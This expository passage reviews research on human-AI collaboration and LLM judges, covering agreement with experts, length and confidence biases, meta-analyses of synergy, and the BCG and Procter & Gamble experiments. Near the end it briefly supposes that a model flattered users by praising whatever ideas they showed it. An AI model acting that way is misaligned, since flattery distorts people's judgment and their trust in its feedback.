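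Across 13 healthcare studies reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the median agreement between LLM judges and experts was 83 percent. Agreement tended to be higher on narrow factual checks than on open-ended text. In one of the studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time, which is a much harder standard to meet.

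Claims that a model beats human raters often depend on a similar mismatch. In the study of managerial advice, the model judge's correlation with the average of the sixteen experts was well above 0.158, the typical correlation between two of them. But an average of sixteen people's ratings is much less noisy than one person's rating. By the arithmetic above, a seventeenth expert, no better than the rest, would correlate with that average at about √(0.158 × 0.75) = 0.34. The model's correlation has to exceed 0.34 to show that it is better than an expert.

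Models can also agree with one another because they share a preference. Akarajaradwong and Nutanong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Examiners and models gave similar marks where the official grading rules settled the matter, but when the examiners split, none of the models took the minority view. Agreement was 0.77 among three leading models and 0.36 among the examiners, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the minority reading is legally defensible, the models agree partly because they all miss it, and adding more models won't help.

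Newer models don't always agree either. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, rated the same 150 conference papers in October and November 2026. Their average ratings ranged from about 4 to above 8 out of 10, and the correlations between different models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

The best safeguard is to have people blindly score a random sample of memos from every group and compare how far the model's scores differ from theirs in each group. In the proposal study, GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted work 0.18 points higher, a gap 0.14 points more favourable to that work than the panel's. Subtracting the 0.14 gives the panel's gap of 0.04. The corrected figure is only as precise as the human sample allows, so even a hundred thousand model scores cannot make up for having only a dozen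 human ones. Using a judge from a different developer than the assistant's is also sensible, but the bar exam suggests that models from different developers may still overlook the same things.

### Length, confidence and the AI label

Clear writing deserves some credit, since directors have to read the memo, but it becomes a problem when raters mistake it for sound analysis. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants who used an assistant wrote answers that read better but were wrong more often. A panel that scores writing and correctness separately can detect this if someone checks the facts.

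Length is the easiest feature to test. When Zarei and colleagues let models write summaries of any length, the longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons in which their model judges picked a winner, though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57 percent. They also cite earlier evidence that people rate longer summaries higher.

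The drop could mean that the judges had been rewarding either padding or useful detail. *Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguishes the two with a pair of edits, one that pads an answer with filler and one that cuts a complete answer short. A judge who rewards only length prefers the longer version both times, while one who rewards content prefers the version without filler and the complete answer. Claude marked padding down slightly and three other models preferred the padded version, but all four usually rated the shortened answer as worse. The researcher can test her human panel with the same two edits. Setting a page limit for the memos also reduces the problem from the start.

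Confident wording is harder to control. In *Style over Substance*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 research papers in a confident and a hedged style without changing the content. All six model reviewers preferred the confident version, 1.3 to 7 times as often as the hedged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21 percent of the papers only in their confident form and 2.8 percent only in their hedged form. How native the English sounded made little difference.

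Most of this effect looks like a penalty for hedging. All six models scored the hedged versions, which had about nine times as many qualifying words, below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions above the originals. On the Brazil memo, this penalty would lower the score of an analyst who honestly reports a 40 percent chance of success. The researcher can test her raters for it by giving them the same memo in a hedged and a confident style.

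People may also mark down work because they know an AI was involved. In 16 experiments with 27,491 people, Raj, Berg and Seamans found in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* that readers rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped to write it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2 percent, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. But Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no change in average ratings when 254 people read very short stories under different labels, though they assumed that the "AI" stories had taken much less effort.

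Swapping authorship labels gives the cleanest measure of judges' bias toward text labeled as human. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 people pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3 percent of the time without labels, 47.8 percent with correct labels, and 61.5 percent with the labels reversed. Reversing the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points. It moved the choices of 13 language models doing the same task by 34.3 points, so telling a model judge who wrote a memo may bias it more than telling a person would.

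The penalty may depend on how much the AI did. Leysen and colleagues had AI reviewers rate conference papers, changing only the statement of AI use in each paper. Ratings did not fall significantly when the statement said that AI had helped with writing, code or research, but every reviewer gave lower average ratings when it said that AI had done all the work.

Raters in a blind rating are not told which work involved AI, but they may still suspect it. GPT-4.1 could tell which of the 70 student proposals came from teams with AI about 67 percent of the time, and human raters may pick up similar clues. The obvious check is to ask raters for a guess after they have scored, but a link between low scores and guesses of "AI" would not prove that suspicion lowered the scores. The link can also arise because raters attribute work they dislike to machines. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people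 who love a piece of AI-made art tend to think a human made it. Only randomly assigned labels show whether the suspicion or the dislike came first. If the company would tell its directors that an assistant helped with the memo, it may want a labelled score as well as a blind one, since the directors will read the memo knowing this.

### Checking ratings against results

Two experiments later checked whether their ratings predicted what happened next. Both used AI from 2024, so their estimates of AI's ability are out of date, but the experiments are still useful tests of the raters.

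*Collaborating with AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Ju and Aral paired people with either another person or a GPT-4o agent in October 2024. The participants made 11,024 advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and those working with the AI produced 50 percent more each than those working with a person. Other people rated the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Those by human-AI teams scored 0.33 points higher for text and 0.13 lower for images, and raters were equally likely to say they would click on advertisements from either type of team. The human-AI teams' texts were also more alike, which raters are unlikely to notice when they score one advertisement at a time.

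Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X in January and February 2025. Users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times, and the two kinds of team did about equally well. The ratings had some predictive value. Each extra point for text went with a click rate 0.007 percentage points higher, about a twentieth of the average rate, and each extra point for the image went with a cost per click 29 cents lower. Once text and image quality were taken into account, raters' statements about whether they would click did not help predict clicks. AI raters did worse than people on the overall comparison because they expected the human-AI teams' advertisements to attract more clicks. The live results are also an imperfect measure, because X's software decided who saw each advertisement.

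*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested research ideas by carrying them out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. Reviewers had already scored the written proposals. Forty-three researchers then each took a randomly assigned idea on a topic they knew, spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 experts scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

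| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their scores then fell significantly more. They ended up lower, though the final difference is not significant when each idea counts once. It becomes significant on most measures if all 181 reviews count separately, but four or five reviews of one project provide little evidence about AI ideas in general. The experiment compared people's ideas with the AI's, so it doesn't show how a human-AI team would have done.

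The first reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would work, while the second group could see whether it had. The second group also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that few of the first reviewers had considered. Some AI ideas called for impressive tests with human evaluators, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six ideas did not change the result.

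The appliance company can't open in sixteen countries to find out which memos were right, but it could pick a few recommendations at random from each group. Someone could then spend a week on the first steps, such as calling the distributors a memo names and getting real shipping quotes, and the panel could score those memos again. If the assisted memos lose more points than the others, then in the first round the panel was probably rewarding plans that only sounded good.

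## What the pooled experiments show

Before paying for its own experiment, the appliance company can look at the hundreds that researchers have already run. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate the average effect and how much effects vary around it. The company has only one kind of memo to write, so the variation matters to it as much as the average.

### How pooling works

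Researchers put every result on a common scale, such as Hedges' g, and then take a weighted average. The usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the experiment's standard error. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of a handbook for medical reviewers. Suppose a large experiment finds an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, and a small one finds 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2. Their weights are 100 and 25, so the pooled effect is (100 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.8) / 125 = 0.32.

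This calculation assumes that both experiments measure the same true effect. If the true effect varies between tasks, researchers use a random-effects model, which adds the variance of the true effects (τ²) to each experiment's error variance. With τ² = 0.40, the weights become 1/0.41 = 2.4 and 1/0.44 = 2.3, and the average rises to 0.49. The large experiment now gets only slightly more weight than the small one, because even a very precise estimate of the effect on one task is little help in predicting the effect on others.

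A random-effects average can show a clear benefit even though the treatment fails in some settings. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (Riley, Higgins and Deeks, 2011) gives a made-up example of ten trials of a blood-pressure drug. The average effect is −0.33, where a negative number means lower blood pressure, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.48 to −0.18, so the drug works on average. But the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from −0.76 to 0.09, so the drug may do nothing in some settings.

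Many meta-analyses report only I², the percentage of variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* warns against reading I² as a measure of how much effects vary. An I² of 90 percent can occur when all the effects are large and beneficial, or when they range from helpful to harmful.

### Before language models

For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers gave 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Most of the AI systems were not generative, and 65 of the effect sizes came from experiments with a mock-up like the one in the hotel and bird experiments.

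| Experiments | Effect sizes | Augmentation (g) | Synergy (g) | 95% interval for synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

On average, people did better with AI help than without it, but worse than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was stronger. Synergy averaged 0.19 on creation tasks, which looks more hopeful for the Brazil memo, but 34 effect sizes are too few to distinguish that from zero. The difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant (p = 0.006), though results also varied a lot among decision tasks. Synergy averaged −0.53 when people gave a yes-or-no answer and −0.81 when they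 estimated a number, which Vaccaro and colleagues count as a decision. When people chose among several categories, it averaged 0.11, not far from the 0.19 for creation tasks.

Relative strength was a much better predictor. When the person is stronger, synergy and augmentation are the same comparison, and the table gives 0.46 and 0.40 only because the figures come from different statistical models. When the AI was stronger, its help raised people's performance by 0.74 standard deviations but left them 0.54 below the AI. They closed a little over half of the gap, ignoring a slight difference between the standard deviations used. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to take advice on it.

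The overall synergy figure therefore depends heavily on which experiments researchers ran. The AI was stronger in two thirds of the comparisons. If the split had been even, a simple average of −0.54 and 0.46 would have put synergy at −0.04, too close to zero to conclude that a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues report an I² of 93.8 percent for augmentation and 97.7 percent for synergy, and a more useful measure, τ², of 0.40 and 1.19. With these figures, Riley and colleagues' approach gives a prediction interval of about −0.6 to 1.9 for augmentation and −2.4 to 1.9 for synergy. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, AI help improves people's performance in about 84 percent of cases and worsens it in the rest. Synergy would be positive in about 42 percent of cases, despite its negative average. This estimate fits the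 raw results fairly well, as 44 percent of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy on decision tasks showed positive synergy.

### With generative AI

The October 2026 meta-analysis covers only generative AI. Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents built on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do most of the reviewing. The agents screened 15,495 records, read the papers that looked relevant, and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them. The system repeats the process as new papers appear, so the results will change.

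Augmentation averaged 0.53 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) across all 451 experiments in the collection. Synergy averaged −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18) across the 54 experiments that also scored the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those 54 may not be typical. If the memos' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, these averages correspond to a gain of about 1.1 points over analysts alone and a loss of 0.7 points against the better of the analysts and the AI.

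Synergy seemed to be improving in the 2024 meta-analysis, where it rose from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023. The rise did not continue in the newer experiments, but the two collections hardly overlap and contain different tasks. The difference between −0.23 and −0.35 is small enough to be due to chance.

The upward bias in the better-of-the-two baseline may explain some of the −0.35 loss but not most of it, because with 25 people per group the bias is at most about 0.11 standard deviations. Leaving out the eight of 54 experiments with unusually extreme results shrinks the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

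Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for features of the experiments that went with better results:

- **Relative strength.** Augmentation was larger when the AI alone was stronger than the person alone (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was concentrated in decision tasks, while people and AI scored about equally on creation tasks. The corresponding split for synergy, so striking in 2024, is not among the differences they highlight.
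- **Division of labour.** Augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031) were both higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 collection had only four effect sizes from experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few to detect a difference.
- **Explanations.** Augmentation was higher when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002). In 2024, explanations had made no significant difference.
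- **Participants.** Crowd workers gained less than other people (p < 0.001).

These comparisons can suggest what to test next, but they don't show what causes better results. Vaccaro and colleagues examined each feature separately, although the features overlap. If experiments that divide the work also tend to recruit professionals, for example, their better results may come from the professionals' skill rather than the division. The paper also doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, which makes the p-value of 0.031 especially weak evidence.

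The automated reviewing adds another source of error. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also had a separate agent, built on Claude Fable 5.1, repeat some of the work. It agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions made after reading the full paper, and the disagreements at the second stage were over papers it could not open. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. That is reassuring, but if one paper in ten contained such an error, a random sample of 30 would include none of those papers about 4 percent of the time. Two AI models may also misread a paper in the same way.

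The augmentation figure may also be too high because small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. Smaller experiments reported larger gains (p < 0.001), as they would if such results were missing. A standard procedure for estimating how many results are missing found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this does not settle whether any are. The 2024 collection showed the same pattern for augmentation, but neither collection showed it clearly for synergy.

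The 2026 meta-analysis also excludes studies that are not in English or have not passed peer review. Peer review takes months, so few experiments with the newest models could have been included.

Individual experiments can differ from the average result even when the AI is stronger than the person. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered questions alone and then with a model. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 71 percent right by itself, better than the average person, but people working with it did better still. Llama-3.1-8B got 39 percent right, worse than the average person, and people also improved with its help. Practice could have contributed to the gains because everyone worked alone first, but the researchers' statistical checks suggest that the order did not produce the main results.

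### Feedback on outcomes

People may fail to benefit from an AI because they never find out when it is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants usually had no chance to learn. The typical experiment had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback.

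Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.34, with a 95 percent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of −0.01 to 0.69. They estimate an 84 percent probability that feedback is associated with higher synergy, so considerable doubt remains.

The pattern was stronger when the AI explained its answers. Synergy was 0.30 when participants got explanations with feedback and −0.31 when they got explanations without it. A plausible reason is that an explanation makes any answer more convincing, and people learn to tell good explanations from bad ones only by seeing whether the answers were right. This might also be why explanations made no difference on average in 2024.

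But the figure of 0.30 has an interval of −0.18 to 0.48 and is based on only 24 effect sizes from four papers. Participants in those experiments did tasks such as predicting whether offenders would reoffend, classifying product reviews and labeling images. None of the 74 papers randomized feedback, so the experiments that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, accounting for each feature Vaccaro and colleagues had examined, one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

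Even if feedback does help, the company can't easily supply it. In the experiments, feedback nearly always came after every case, whereas the analyst may wait three years to learn how Brazil went. Her manager could show her the panel's scores after each memo, but she would learn what the panel likes, which is not quite the same as learning when the assistant is wrong. Only one of the ten papers with feedback involved a creation task, translating computer code, and code is much easier to check than a memo.

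### Creative work

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies in which people or AI wrote stories, proposed products or thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. These tasks are closer to the memo in that they have many acceptable answers. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the studies most often used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

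In the analysis by Holzner and colleagues, people who worked with AI scored 0.27 higher on creativity than people who worked alone, with a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.53. The estimate is based on only 21 effect sizes, and leaving out certain ones makes the interval include zero. The reported τ² of 0.33 implies a prediction interval of roughly −0.9 to 1.5. Holzner and colleagues did not compare the teams with the AI alone, so their analysis measures augmentation but not synergy.

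AI alone scored about the same as people alone (−0.05), but the pattern of results suggested that some studies were missing. Correcting for them moved the figure to 0.36 in the AI's favour. If the correction is right, even these older models did better than the average participant.

The gain from working with AI was 0.65 for lay people, −0.06 for academics and −0.02 for people in business. The last figure is the most relevant to the company's analysts, but its interval runs from −0.58 to 0.54, so the true effect could be a medium-sized benefit or a medium-sized harm. The gain was large for product ideas (0.74) but almost zero for creative writing (0.05). People also gained more from GPT-3.5 than from the more capable GPT-4, but the studies differed in their tasks and participants as well as in their models, so this doesn't mean that a weaker model makes a better assistant.

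The largest effect was on variety. Ideas people produced with AI were more alike than ideas they produced alone (effect size −0.86). This estimate comes from only six effect sizes in four studies, but it stayed clearly negative whichever one Holzner and colleagues left out. More uniform memos may not matter if the company needs one memo about Brazil. But if it asks ten analysts to suggest ten new markets, they could all recommend the same three countries, even if AI makes their memos better written.

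### From the average to one memo

The pooled results support a modest expectation that the assistant will help the company's analysts, but they give no reason to assume that analysts using it will write better memos than it could write alone. A vendor who promises that its assistant will raise memo scores by 5 points is promising an effect of 2.5 standard deviations, well above the prediction interval for augmentation in the 2024 collection.

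The pooled experiments are a poor guide to the size of the benefit on this memo. In 85 percent of the 2024 comparisons, researchers scored people's decisions for accuracy against a right answer. According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 comparisons took place in laboratories or online. The 2026 collection is closer to the analysts' situation because its participants used generative AI, but it mixes many kinds of work, and its evidence on synergy comes from only 54 experiments.

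A small pilot in the company would therefore be more informative than its size suggests. If 25 analysts wrote with the assistant and 25 without it, the error variance of the result would be about 2/25 = 0.08, which gives it a weight of 12.5. If the memo is like a task drawn at random from the 2024 collection, the pooled average of 0.64 has a weight of 1/0.40 = 2.5 as a prediction for it. If the panel then found a gain of only 0.2 points, or 0.1 standard deviations, the best combined estimate would be (12.5 × 0.1 + 2.5 × 0.64) / 15 = 0.19, much closer to the pilot's result than to the pooled average. With only five analysts in each group, the pilot would have an error variance of 0.40 and get the same weight as the pooled average of all 106 experiments.

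The pilot should also include memos written by the assistant alone, because the company can't look up whether its analysts or its assistant would do better. It may have to check again whenever it changes models, since a better model can overtake the analysts on a task where they were stronger.

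## Writing an analysis, a plan or a recommendation

Few of the pooled experiments asked anyone to write something like the Brazil memo. The best-known exception took place in May and June 2023 at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science*. The consultants used GPT-4, then the most capable model available, so the results don't show what AI can do now. They are still the clearest demonstration that an assistant can make a recommendation more convincing but less likely to be right.

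### 758 consultants

The 758 participants made up about 7 percent of the firm's consultants who do not manage others. Of these, 385 were randomly assigned to develop a new shoe and 373 to solve a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to measure their starting skill. They then did their assigned task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. Their results affected their bonuses.

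The shoe exercise had 18 questions and a 90-minute limit. Participants proposed at least ten ideas for a neglected market, picked one, divided customers into segments, wrote a 500-word memo to their boss and drafted a press release. Three business students scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

In the business case, participants had up to an hour to write a note telling a chief executive which of three brands had the most potential for growth. They worked from a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. BCG consultants marked each recommendation right or wrong. Other raters, who did not know the right answer, scored how coherent and persuasive each note was.

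| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe exercise: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe exercise: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Business case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business case: coherence (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe exercise, GPT-4 raised quality by 1.3 points, or 1.5 with the overview. These gains are about 2.4 and 3.0 standard deviations, far larger than one would expect from the pooled experiments. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Each consultant's score averages as many as 18 answers, so luck on single answers largely cancels out and the scores lie close together, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If single memos had a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the Brazil example, a gain of 1.3 points would be an effect of 0.65 standard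 deviations, almost exactly the average augmentation in the 2024 meta-analysis.

The time limit probably also made the assistant more useful. Consultants had 90 minutes for 18 questions, or five minutes each, and those without AI took 84 minutes to reach the last one. An analyst with a whole day to write one memo has less need for fast drafting.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues had design students with footwear experience rescore all 18 answers, and the gains were slightly larger, at 1.6 and 1.7 points. When such students rated only the creativity of each shoe idea, the gains were about half a point.

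In the 2023 working paper, scores rose 43 percent with GPT-4 for consultants in the lower half on the first task and 17 percent for those in the upper half. Part of that difference would probably have appeared without any AI, because the comparison is between each consultant's first and second scores. People who score unusually low or high on one task because of luck tend to score closer to the average on the next. The first score predicted the second only weakly. Among people in the same condition, consultants who had scored a full point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second.

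### A wrong answer that reads better

The consultants had to write a persuasive note, as they would for a real client, but the business case had a right answer, so it is not an open-ended judgment task in the sense used here. Dell'Acqua and colleagues could see the harm because they could check the recommendations against that answer. With GPT-4, the share of consultants who recommended the right brand fell by 19 percentage points on average, while the notes became more coherent.

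Suppose nobody had known the right answer, as with the Brazil memo. The raters' scores would have been the only evidence, and they show a benefit of about 0.5 standard deviations from GPT-4 and 0.8 from GPT-4 with the overview. The firm would have adopted the assistant and made the training compulsory, choosing the arrangement under which its consultants gave the most wrong advice. (The overview's extra harm is uncertain, since the difference between 71 and 60 percent could be due to chance, p = 0.08.)

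Raters could not have used coherence to pick out the correct notes either. Consultants who chose the wrong brand without AI scored 5.3 for coherence, and GPT-4 added roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points to wrong answers. A wrong note written with GPT-4 therefore scored about 7, while a right one written without it scored 6.0. These figures are rough because only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong. Still, a director who judges notes by their coherence would tend to prefer wrong ones written with GPT-4 to right ones written without it.

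Whoever checks the facts in the Brazil memos should therefore also go back to the folder to see what each memo left out. In the BCG case, a careful reader could find the decisive details in the interviews. On many real assignments, the decisive fact is not in the folder, so neither the panel nor the analyst can catch the error by reading more carefully.

### Can anyone know the boundary beforehand?

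Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven pattern the "jagged technological frontier". AI can improve a consultant's work on one task and harm it on another that looks equally hard. They argue that workers can't easily tell which tasks AI will help with, even when the tasks are familiar.

The word "frontier" is ambiguous because it can describe how well the model does a task alone or how it affects the people who use it. If a task is "outside the frontier" whenever people do worse with AI, then it is true by definition that AI makes people do worse on tasks outside the frontier, and nobody can tell which tasks those are until the experiment is over.

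The BCG experiment partly avoids this circularity. The researchers tested both sets of tasks on GPT-4 beforehand and adjusted them several times, until simple prompts produced good answers about shoes and a wrong answer to the business case. The experiment then tested whether skilled consultants, who were free to ignore GPT-4, would notice that it was wrong, and many did not.

But the researchers found the boundary by running the model on the task and comparing its answer with one they already knew. An analyst facing a new market can't do that. The researchers' preregistered plan didn't mention a frontier or describe the tasks in detail, and only one task lay outside the frontier. A single task can show that AI can mislead experts, but showing that the boundary is jagged would take many. A direct test would ask consultants to predict which tasks a model will fail, out of fifty for example,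 and then run the model on all of them.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why such a boundary is a problem for users. In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answer at scattered points on it. Between two of these points, it makes the best estimate it can from the answers at both. The expected squared error for a task at distance a from one point and b from the other is ab/(a + b), so in a gap of length L it is zero at the ends, L/4 in the middle and L/6 on average.

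Suppose half the gaps are 2 units long and half are 8. The average gap is 5 units, but the long gaps cover 80 percent of the line, so the gap around a task averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 units. A test that weighted every gap equally would make the AI look more reliable than its users find it.

Gans sets the value of using the AI at 1 − error/q, where q is larger when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and the value of working without it at 0. If q = 1, someone who uses the AI for everything gets 1 − 6.8/6 = −0.13 on average and would be better off without it. With the same AI, someone who can tell short gaps from long ones and uses it only in the short ones gains 0.67 on a fifth of the tasks, or 0.13 overall.

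If a better model halves every gap, the person who uses it for everything gains 1 − 3.4/6 = 0.43. The largest possible error is now 4/4 = 1, so she should not refuse its help on any task, and a map of its weak spots would not help her. The map would become useful again for a decision where mistakes do more harm. Long gaps are also still four times as long as short ones, so a model can improve a great deal and still fail in surprising places.

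This is an argument rather than evidence, and it doesn't account for people who notice that an answer is wrong. But it does separate how good the model is on average from how well its users know where it is bad, two questions that people often confuse.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) suggests a way to predict whether a model can do a task without trying it on that task. Evaluators would measure the model's underlying capabilities and compare them with what the task demands, much as they could predict that an athlete who can jump two metres will fail at three. The same kind of profile could in principle describe a person and an AI working together. For the Brazil memo, someone would first have to work out which capabilities it demands, and the BCG case shows how hard that is. Getting that case right depended on noticing what the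 interviews implied about the figures, though it looked like an exercise in reading a spreadsheet.

So evaluators may be able to predict some of a model's failures, but they still need experiments to find out whether its users will catch them. The appliance company could start by having the assistant write memos on old decisions whose main pitfalls the company now understands. If the memos miss most of those pitfalls, the company will have learned something about the assistant's limits before anyone relies on it for Brazil.

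### What newer models change

GPT-4's performance in 2023 is weak evidence of which tasks lie outside the frontier today, and the BCG case may well be inside it now. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that AI has passed human experts on a wide range of clearly specified tasks whose results can be checked. It finds people still ahead in reliability over long tasks, genuine novelty and calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right), all of which a market-entry memo needs to some degree.

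*EuroExec* (2026) used tasks closer to the memo. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a human expert answered decision tasks for European executives. Two specialists graded each answer without knowing where it came from. They liked the human's answer best 74 percent of the time, compared with the 14 percent expected from picking among the seven answers at random. Newer models have appeared since, so the gap may be smaller now. The experts and models worked separately, so the study didn't test how an expert would do with a model's help.

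A better model shifts the balance between gains and losses mainly by being wrong less often. On the BCG case, which GPT-4 got wrong, its help lowered the share of right answers from 84 to 71 percent. Suppose, as an invented example, that its help raises the share from 84 to 95 percent on cases it gets right. The gain of 11 points and the loss of 13 cancel out if the model is wrong on 46 percent of cases, and the consultants do better with it overall if it is wrong on fewer. For consultants who also got the overview, whose share of right answers fell to 60 percent, the break-even point is 31 percent.

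A single case chosen to defeat the model therefore shows how much damage an error can do, but not whether the assistant is worth having, which depends on how often such cases come up in a company's own work. The calculation also assumes that people keep checking as carefully as before. If consultants check less carefully as the model improves, each remaining error will do more damage.

### New products at Procter & Gamble

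The BCG consultants worked alone on an imaginary company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, run between May and July 2024, in which employees worked on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. It covers 791 people whom the researchers randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. Of the 791 people, 776 gave complete survey answers.

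At a one-day online workshop, participants wrote five ideas for something like a new product or package, chose one and developed it into a full proposal. Those with AI used GPT-4, or GPT-4o in July, and got an hour of training first. Experts scored the 550 proposals without knowing who had used AI, and each proposal received more than three scores on average.

| Compared with one person without AI | Two people without AI | One person with AI | Two people with AI |
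|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (standard deviations) | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Share rated in the top tenth (5.8% for one person without AI) | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Extra words (381 for one person without AI) | +30 | +505 | +544 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Given the reported standard errors, the true difference is probably between 0.1 standard deviations in the pair's favour and 0.35 in favour of the person with AI. For the appliance company, that would make the assistant a cheap substitute for a second analyst.

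Whether AI helps people who already have a colleague is less clear. Pairs with AI scored only 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The researchers stress that pairs with AI were 2.6 times as likely as a person alone without AI to write a proposal in the top tenth. But pairs with AI were not significantly more likely to do so than pairs without AI (p = 0.19) or single people with AI (p = 0.06). The reported percentages work out to about 19 top proposals from pairs with AI and 11 from pairs without. The researchers also added this measure during the study, and it was not part of their original plan.

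Working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose marketing ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. This could help with a market-entry memo, where an analyst who knows finance may forget about import rules. Raters scored how technical the proposals were, but nobody tested whether the staff could defend them, so the result does not show that either group had acquired the other's expertise.

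The researchers also argue that AI made up for inexperience, but there was hardly any deficit to make up. Among people working alone without AI, those who rarely develop new products scored almost exactly the same as more experienced people (−0.01 and 0.01 standard deviations). Inexperienced people with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those without, which matches the 0.31 that experienced people gained from working in pairs. Experienced people gained at least as much from AI, at 0.43.

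The five initial ideas were better on average when people had AI, so AI did more than polish the final text. But people with AI were worse at choosing among their ideas. They picked the one that experts rated highest about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for pairs without AI and 20 percent for a random choice. The ideas they developed were still better, because the higher average quality of their initial ideas more than made up for the poorer choices.

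The researchers conclude that AI raises the quality of ideas while human judgment remains valuable for selecting them. The first claim is well supported. On the second, people chose less well after generating ideas with AI, but the experiment did not have the AI choose, so it can't show that people choose better than AI does. It is also unclear how many participants with AI asked it which idea to pick. People may have chosen less well because they know their own ideas better than ones they took from a model, or because the model praised whatever they showed it.

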